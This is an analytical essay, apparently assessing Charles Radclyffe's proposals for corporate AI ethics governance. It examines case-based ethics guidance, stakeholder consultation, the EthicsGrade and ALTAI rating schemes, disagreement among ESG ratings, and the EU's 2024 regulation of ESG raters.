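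In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written rules. They asked 35 members of three Reddit forums whether comments should stay up or come down, and 60 other people, in two groups, to rate how toxic social media posts were. With the rules, participants read the guidelines and then decided. With the cases, they marked which of 15 similar past cases applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, decisions based on cases matched the group's recorded judgements more often, by 16 to 23 percentage points, while the fifth showed no significant difference. Chen and Zhang measured agreement with a group's existing judgements, which is a fair test for Radclyffe because he wants firms to follow their stakeholders and doesn't claim to know the right answers.

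The experiment supports a stricter system than Radclyffe's, though. Participants also made a decision after reading the cases without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules. Radclyffe's engineers, who use examples to fill in the blanks, seem closer to making free decisions. A firm could make its cases more binding by requiring engineers who depart from one to explain in writing why it doesn't apply. Merck has a similar requirement for leaders who reject its panel's advice.

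Ten cases may also be too few. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy became unpredictable when people had only one or three cases to work from. In some groups it levelled off at three or five cases, while in another it was still improving at ten. Those cases were also chosen from a larger collection as the most similar to the problem at hand. A firm with ten cases in total, on subjects as different as facial recognition and late-night emails, might have only one that resembles a new problem, or none.

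A firm can work through invented cases before real ones arise. For self-driving cars, Radclyffe and Nodell propose mock trials. A manufacturer could invent an accident, have people argue for and against what the car did, and record the verdict and the reasons while it can still change the software. For example, a car might brake hard to spare a dog and be hit by the van behind. The participants would decide whether the passengers, the van driver or the dog's owner had a fair complaint. A mock trial would bring in the opposing arguments that a firm's internal decisions usually lack. But the jury would know that nobody had really been hurt, and might judge a real crash differently.

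McNamara and colleagues found a hint that real cases influence engineers. Nineteen of their 63 students recognised the Dieselgate story in the questionnaire, and none of the 19 was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers hadn't chosen at random who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Volkswagen had also paid about $30 billion by then, so the students may have learned mainly that cheating is likely to be caught.

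Cases can also conflict. Suppose the firm wants a camera at the factory gate to keep out intruders and record when employees arrive. The factory case favours the camera because it improves security, but the office case counts against it because it scans employees for convenience. To settle the matter, someone has to state the principle behind the earlier decisions, perhaps that the firm will scan its employees' faces only where security requires it. Lawyers do the same when they look for the *ratio decidendi* of a case, the reasoning on which the decision depended.

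Radclyffe's method therefore produces principles, but they are narrower than those in Samsung's brochure and come with examples that help clarify their meaning. Chen and Zhang also expect rules and cases to work best together, and *Case Repositories* (2023) presents collections of cases as a complement to written principles for AI. Radclyffe's complaint is more convincing against firms that publish principles without cases than against principles in general.

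### What a project team has to do

Engineers need an occasion to consult the cases. Radclyffe and Nodell want ethics checkpoints from the start of a project, and one of their examples is a system for making credit decisions. Before building it, a bank could ask whether its customers would accept a loan refusal based on their shopping habits, or would want to speak to a person. Once the bank has built the system around shopping data and set a launch date, redesigning it because customers wouldn't accept such refusals would be very expensive.

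Many companies consult users much later than this. Deng and colleagues found that firms have involved users more since 2023, but mostly through intermediaries such as user researchers, and after the core features are final. Users therefore help find faults in a product but have little say in whether the firm should build it.

Radclyffe and Nodell also want firms to give users specific explanations, and use a request for a date of birth as an example. A shop might say only that it collects personal data to improve its services. If it instead said it needed to check that the customer was over 18, the customer could judge whether the request was reasonable, and might ask why the shop wanted the exact date. If an engineer can't explain why the shop needs a date of birth, the form probably shouldn't ask for it.

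Their other supporting practice is an internal channel for reporting concerns. This helps only if managers respond. According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen raised objections to the cheating software with management but didn't go to the authorities. Deng and colleagues cite two studies that recommend an external channel for when the internal one fails.

All these practices take time, and a lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than vague principles. A developer facing a release deadline could ignore a file of cases as easily as a code of conduct. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Some staff feared that their own procedures were becoming box-ticking exercises because they had no time to do them properly. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software developers,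 and 14 of the 22 who put release deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations.

### Whom does the firm hear?

Radclyffe argues that stakeholder engagement matters for companies of every size, and on the podcast he gave one small and one large example. The small company was Basecamp, which makes project-management software and had fewer than 100 employees. About a third of them left within a short time in 2021, which he blamed on poor engagement.

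The details of the Basecamp case fit Radclyffe's diagnosis less neatly. The employees left after the company banned political discussion on its internal systems and closed its staff committees, including one on diversity. Its founders had heard employees' concerns at length before they decided to end the discussion, and they published the decision with their reasons, as Radclyffe recommends. If Basecamp failed at engagement, it failed by refusing to change its plans in response to what employees said, and mapping its stakeholders would not have prevented that.

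His example of a large firm was Facebook, which then had nearly three billion users. According to Radclyffe, the company says it can't talk to everyone. He replied that its size makes an effective strategy more important, and that if Facebook can't find a way to engage on that scale, it is "certainly too big an organization". He meant this objection to be separate from the one about monopoly.

Size alone is a weak excuse for not consulting users, because pollsters can learn what a country thinks from a few thousand people. From 2009 Facebook let all its users vote on changes to its policies, but promised to follow the result only if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes that would end the voting system, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. The voters made up less than 0.1 per cent of Facebook's users, so the result wasn't binding, and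 the company ended the votes. A random sample would have given a better picture of what users wanted, since an open vote mostly attracts people who feel strongly. But no method of consultation would make three billion people agree, and Radclyffe doesn't explain how much a company's users can disagree before the company counts as too big.

Smaller firms can also end up listening to the loudest groups. In the facial-recognition example, permanent factory workers may have a union to represent them, while the contract cleaners who pass the same cameras may have no one. Deng and colleagues found that many companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised communities, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Some firms rely on complaints to customer support, but they rarely design that channel to identify concerns about fairness or harm.

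A firm that hears everyone still has to weigh what they tell it. Radclyffe described ethical issues to Grady as trade-offs, but his steps include no rule for making them. At the factory, the firm that decides security outweighs privacy also owns the goods the cameras protect. Publishing its reasons gives the workers something specific to challenge. They could ask how many break-ins the factory has had, or whether a higher fence would be enough.

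## Can the quality of a firm's ethics governance be measured?

Even when a company publishes a decision and its reasons, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it consulted anyone first. Radclyffe wants independent ratings to provide that information, and he begins his case for them with the difference between CSR and ESG. In the techUK article, he describes CSR as a mindset in which companies announce principles, commission single initiatives and market their intentions. ESG, in his account, connects a company's daily work with its strategy and its investors. It can also "be measured and rated", which lets investors compare a company with its rivals and its own past.

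Ratings are meant to give even managers with no interest in ethics a financial reason to improve. Radclyffe said on the Georgian Impact Podcast that companies that ignore raters' surveys increasingly pay a higher cost of capital, meaning that investors and lenders want a better return. He thinks investors want to match their capital to their values, though he said he was not one of the people who believe ESG investments earn more than others. He also thinks investors need help spotting "watermelons", companies that look green on the outside but are red in the middle. One of his examples was the fashion brand Boohoo, which he said looked environmentally friendly while treating workers abysmally.

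In their 2020 white paper, Radclyffe and Nodell forecast that investors and consumers would demand ratings of digital ethics. Radclyffe later compared a rating for consumers to the energy label on a fridge. He accepted that many people would still choose a phone by its price, features or design, but thought some would care how well its maker controlled its AI.

The forecast has been more accurate about investors than about consumers, whose phones still come without an ethics label. Glass Lewis now studies how large companies oversee AI because shareholders want to know, but a company can give them that information without any rating.

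### Seven criteria and five stars

The white paper offers a maturity matrix for producing such ratings. An assessor grades the firm on seven criteria, each from zero to five stars. "Maturity" is a term from software engineering, where maturity models measure how settled and repeatable an organisation's procedures are. A software supplier with a high grade has reliable procedures, though any particular program it writes may still be bad.

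Radclyffe and Nodell give the example of an Edinburgh start-up whose ethics team is entirely Scottish. If the firm sells across the UK, it can earn no more than four stars, because the people discussing ethics come from only one part of its market. By the same reasoning, it could earn five with the same team if it sold only in Scotland. It could therefore lose a star by expanding into England, even if it treated no one worse.

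This makes sense if ethics is intersubjective, because the team's job is then to find out what customers think, and it now has customers it may not understand. The cap also stops the firm from making up for the gap by holding more meetings or writing better minutes. But nationality is a crude test of whether a team can speak for customers. Five Edinburgh lawyers may know little about life on a Glasgow housing estate, and hiring a sixth from London would not help much. A Scottish team that regularly interviewed customers in Cardiff and Leeds might do better than a mixed team that interviewed nobody.

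The matrix grades a firm's process for making decisions rather than the decisions themselves, so the two firms that disagreed about a chatbot's gender could both earn full marks. Radclyffe and Nodell hoped this would avoid the subjectivity of judging the decisions. As a result, a customer who sees five stars learns about how the firm makes decisions but doesn't learn directly whether the product is good for them.

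### The review of ALTAI

Three years later Radclyffe examined ALTAI, an attempt at measurement that the European Commission's expert group had published in July 2020. He had earlier claimed the group's "lawful, ethical and robust" scheme as support. A company fills in the online questionnaire about one of its AI systems. The questions cover seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the effect on society and the environment, and accountability. One question is whether the system has a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation, and another is whether the company has considered setting up an ethics review board. The tool then draws a spider diagram with a score on each of seven axes and recommends improvements.

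Radclyffe and colleagues call ALTAI a significant step forward. It covers procedures, whereas earlier efforts stopped at principles. It includes nearly everything relevant, although they would have added the effect on competition. The recommendations give companies a road map, which is useful because people at conferences keep asking where to start. They also take ALTAI as proof that a governance review can produce a score, even though people disagree about what is right.

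Their criticisms are mostly about what the number leaves out:

- ALTAI expects the same of a start-up as of a multinational, so a small firm may hide a low score that is reasonable for its size.
- It makes no allowance for how much a company uses AI. A technology giant whose whole business depends on AI should have close to full marks, while a manufacturer trying out its first dataset needn't.
- It ignores risk, although software that assigns seats on an aircraft needs much less governance than software that flies it.
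- It tells companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights first, but a company that fails this assessment, or skips it, loses no points.
- Companies mark their own homework.
- They can't see how they compare with their peers.

The complaint about risk is the strongest, and it limits how far the complaint about size applies. A three-person company that writes flight-control software should meet the same standard as Boeing, since passengers are in equal danger whoever wrote the code. Allowances for small firms are reasonable only where the risk is low. The review also omits a weakness of peer comparison. If every social network builds content bubbles, the best of them will still harm its users, even though it ranks first among its peers.

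Radclyffe and colleagues hope that scores will protect trust after an accident. A company with a low score could say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it, and one with a high score could say that it had done everything reasonably expected. The strength of the second answer depends on the quality of the questionnaire. If companies come to value the score as a defence, they will have a motive to earn points on whatever is easiest to document.

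ALTAI shows that someone can calculate a score. A useful score must also be reliable, so that different assessors reach roughly the same result, and valid, so that it tracks what it is supposed to measure, which is harder. The review recommends ratings modelled on credit scores, academic grades and car safety schemes. Those all draw on some evidence of performance, which an ethics rating based on governance documents lacks. Lenders can count how many highly rated borrowers default, examiners read what the student wrote, and Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, crashes the car into a barrier.

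### Paperwork and conduct

EthicsGrade was Radclyffe's attempt to put ratings into practice. By mid-2021 it asked 171 questions about each of 232 companies, so a full round required nearly 40,000 answers. An analyst could assess about one company a day. Radclyffe hoped automation would raise this to seven, but thought going any faster would put quality in doubt. Investors paid for the data, and everyone else could download two-page scorecards for free.

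Radclyffe said on the podcast that EthicsGrade looked for evidence of real governance, and that it rated companies well when they disclosed that evidence and badly when they were "a little bit more opaque".

Finextra's *EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings* (2023), a press release, reports some of the firm's scores. Apple scored 65 out of 100, a C. HSBC scored 57 and Wells Fargo 59, both Ds, while TikTok scored 32 and got "NR" in place of a grade. The explanations mostly list what EthicsGrade did not find. At Apple, it found no chief digital officer, no ethics board or council for AI, and no body that could veto a project on ethical grounds. Apple would get the same score whether it had none of these or had given the work to people with other titles without disclosing it.

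Axon shows the opposite error. In May 2022, its outside panel and written duty to consult would probably have earned it a good process score. Weeks later, its chief executive bypassed both to announce the school drones. A later assessment could have lowered the score, but an investor would have learned as much from the news.

Radclyffe can fairly reply that outsiders have little else to go on. A company with good procedures usually gains by describing them, so silence is some evidence that it has none. But this holds only if disclosure takes little effort, and EthicsGrade's own history suggests that it didn't. In A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology*, Radclyffe said that the agency sent each company only the 20 or so questions that mattered most to it and got "a very good response rate". TechRound's later profile, *15. EthicsGrade*, says instead that the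 agency struggled to obtain data that companies had not published. A-Team Insight's *EthicsAnswer Creates ESG-Trained AI to Ease Disclosure Pain* reports that sustainability officers were receiving so many questionnaires, some with as many as 50 questions, that several companies had hired people just to fill them in. Even at a well-run company, an officer might have ignored EthicsGrade's survey for lack of time.

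A rating agency could measure conduct more directly by asking stakeholders whether the company understands them and acts on their objectives, the test Radclyffe had described to Grady. The German office workers in his facial-recognition example would know whether anyone had consulted them about the camera, and whether the answer they got made sense. EthicsGrade had visitors who wanted a free report first answer a short questionnaire about their relationship with the company, including whether they cared more about bees or dolphins. The agency used the answers to work out which risks mattered for each company, but this didn't check whether the company had listened. People who look up ESG reports are also an unusual sample of the public.

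### From rating companies to filling in their forms

EthicsGrade kept growing for a while and was rating around 3,000 companies by the time of the first A-Team Insight article. In April 2023 it began using OpenAI's GPT to write scores and summaries, at first for about 300 of them. It had already built software that predicted companies' answers to EthicsGrade's own survey, to save them time, and it came to see this as the better product. It launched a tool, sold as EthicsAnswer and MagicAnswer, that uses a company's reports to answer other people's ESG questionnaires and shows the evidence for each answer.

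Radclyffe now runs EA Global AI, which continues this work. TechRound's *45. EA Global AI Limited*, which dates from 2025 or later, describes software that fills in tenders, due-diligence forms and ESG disclosures. By June 2026, G2's *EasyAutofill Reviews* described the product as a platform for bids and tenders and did not mention ethics. The company is small, with seven employees and net liabilities of about £830,000 in May 2025, according to Endole's *Ea Global Ai Limited*, a summary of its official filings. There is no sign of new EthicsGrade ratings from 2025 or 2026.

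So Radclyffe moved from asking companies questions to helping them answer. He has a decent argument for it, since staff who spend less time on forms can spend more on improving what the forms ask about, and the software links each answer to its source, which makes a false one easier to catch. But the software also uses only language the company has approved. Once any company can produce a complete, well-worded and sourced response in minutes, a rater who rewards disclosure will find it harder to tell careful companies from the rest.

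Radclyffe had a commercial interest in his forecast of demand for digital ethics ratings. He co-founded EthicsGrade to sell them at about the time he made the forecast, in 2019 or 2020 depending on the account. He was still its chief executive in March 2023, when he and his colleagues recommended a ratings approach for AI. He spoke openly about how EthicsGrade made its money, and his interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence of demand from someone else. The company attributes its later change of business to a shortage of data from the companies it rated, which leaves open how many investors wanted to buy ratings.

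### "Charles Radclyffe's view of the world"

About a year after the white paper expressed hope of escaping subjectivity, Radclyffe acknowledged on the podcast in 2021 that anyone buying EthicsGrade's data was buying "Charles Radclyffe's view of the world", which was not representative of everyone. He said other raters denied bringing their own subjectivity to the work, and called this denial the "big fraud" of the ESG business, "for want of a better word".

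The 2023 scorecards support his view. EthicsGrade criticized both Wells Fargo and TikTok because it had found no clear separation between digital ethics and regulatory compliance. This separation is Radclyffe's own theory, so a bank that managed ethics very well through its compliance department would apparently have lost marks for disagreeing with him.

To show how subjective ESG ratings are, Radclyffe cited a correlation of 0.61 between different agencies' ESG ratings, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Both figures come from a 2019 draft of a study reported by MIT Sloan, the business school, which compared five ESG agencies. The same project has since revised them to 0.54 for ESG ratings and 0.92 for credit ratings, according to the MIT Sloan Sustainability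 Initiative's *The Aggregate Confusion Project*.

Other comparisons show a similar gap. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, looked at about 400 companies and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 between credit ratings. Scores from MSCI, one of the largest ESG agencies, correlated below 0.5 with those of two close competitors. Radclyffe's numbers were slightly out of date, but his point still holds, and it may be even stronger for governance, his own field. In *Navigating the ESG Rating chaos*, Klement reports research by Rajna Gibson and colleagues in which six agencies had an average correlation of 0.43 on environmental matters, 0.32 on social ones and only 0.20 on governance.

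Radclyffe's solution was to personalise the ratings. EthicsGrade would collect the data, and each user would get a rating that fitted their own values. He compared other rating agencies to television with five channels, and EthicsGrade to YouTube.

Suppose EthicsGrade gives a company 80 out of 100 for privacy and 40 for the energy its data centres use. An investor who puts three-quarters of the weight on privacy gets a rating of 70, and one who puts three-quarters on energy gets 50. Both can see that their ratings differ because of the weights they chose. But if the 80 is wrong, perhaps because the analyst relied on a good privacy policy that the company doesn't follow, both ratings are wrong and neither investor can tell.

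The research suggests that this second problem is the bigger one. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019) traced the disagreement among six agencies to three sources. Differences in weights, which personalisation most obviously addresses, accounted for only 6 per cent of it. Scope accounted for 38 per cent, since one agency may count political lobbying while another leaves it out. The remaining 56 per cent came from measurement, where agencies judge the same topic by different evidence, as when one assesses a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Letting users choose their topics as well as their weights would help with scope, provided EthicsGrade had asked about the topics they wanted, but it would not help with measurement.

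Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company affects its scores on particular topics. Radclyffe's view of the world could therefore influence the answers themselves, and a user can't adjust for that.

Noisy ratings can still contain information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find some signal in ESG scores, especially in how the scores relate to stock returns. Researchers can look for this signal partly because several agencies rate the same companies. EthicsGrade described itself in 2023 as the only specialist rater of technology governance across all industries, so nobody could check its grades against those of a similar rater.

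### What the EU requires of raters

An EU regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024, has applied since 2 July 2026. Agencies that offer ratings in the EU must be authorised and supervised by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), though there are transitional arrangements for existing agencies and a lighter temporary regime for small ones. Agencies must publish information about their methods and data sources, and state whether a rating covers the risks a company faces, its effects on the world, or both. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose the weights. An agency that also sells consulting must do so through a separate legal entity, which limits the conflict of interest in advising the companies it grades.

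The regulation leaves the choice of method to the agencies. Berg, Jay and colleagues had argued against standardising the ratings themselves, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it. Berg (2025) adds that the agencies will keep disagreeing anyway, because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome to predict.

These rules come fairly close to what Radclyffe asked for in 2021, which was for raters to admit that they bring a point of view. A digital ethics agency that published letter grades for investors in the EU would probably have to explain why, for example, it marks a bank down for running ethics and compliance together, but it would not have to show that banks which keep them apart treat their customers any better.
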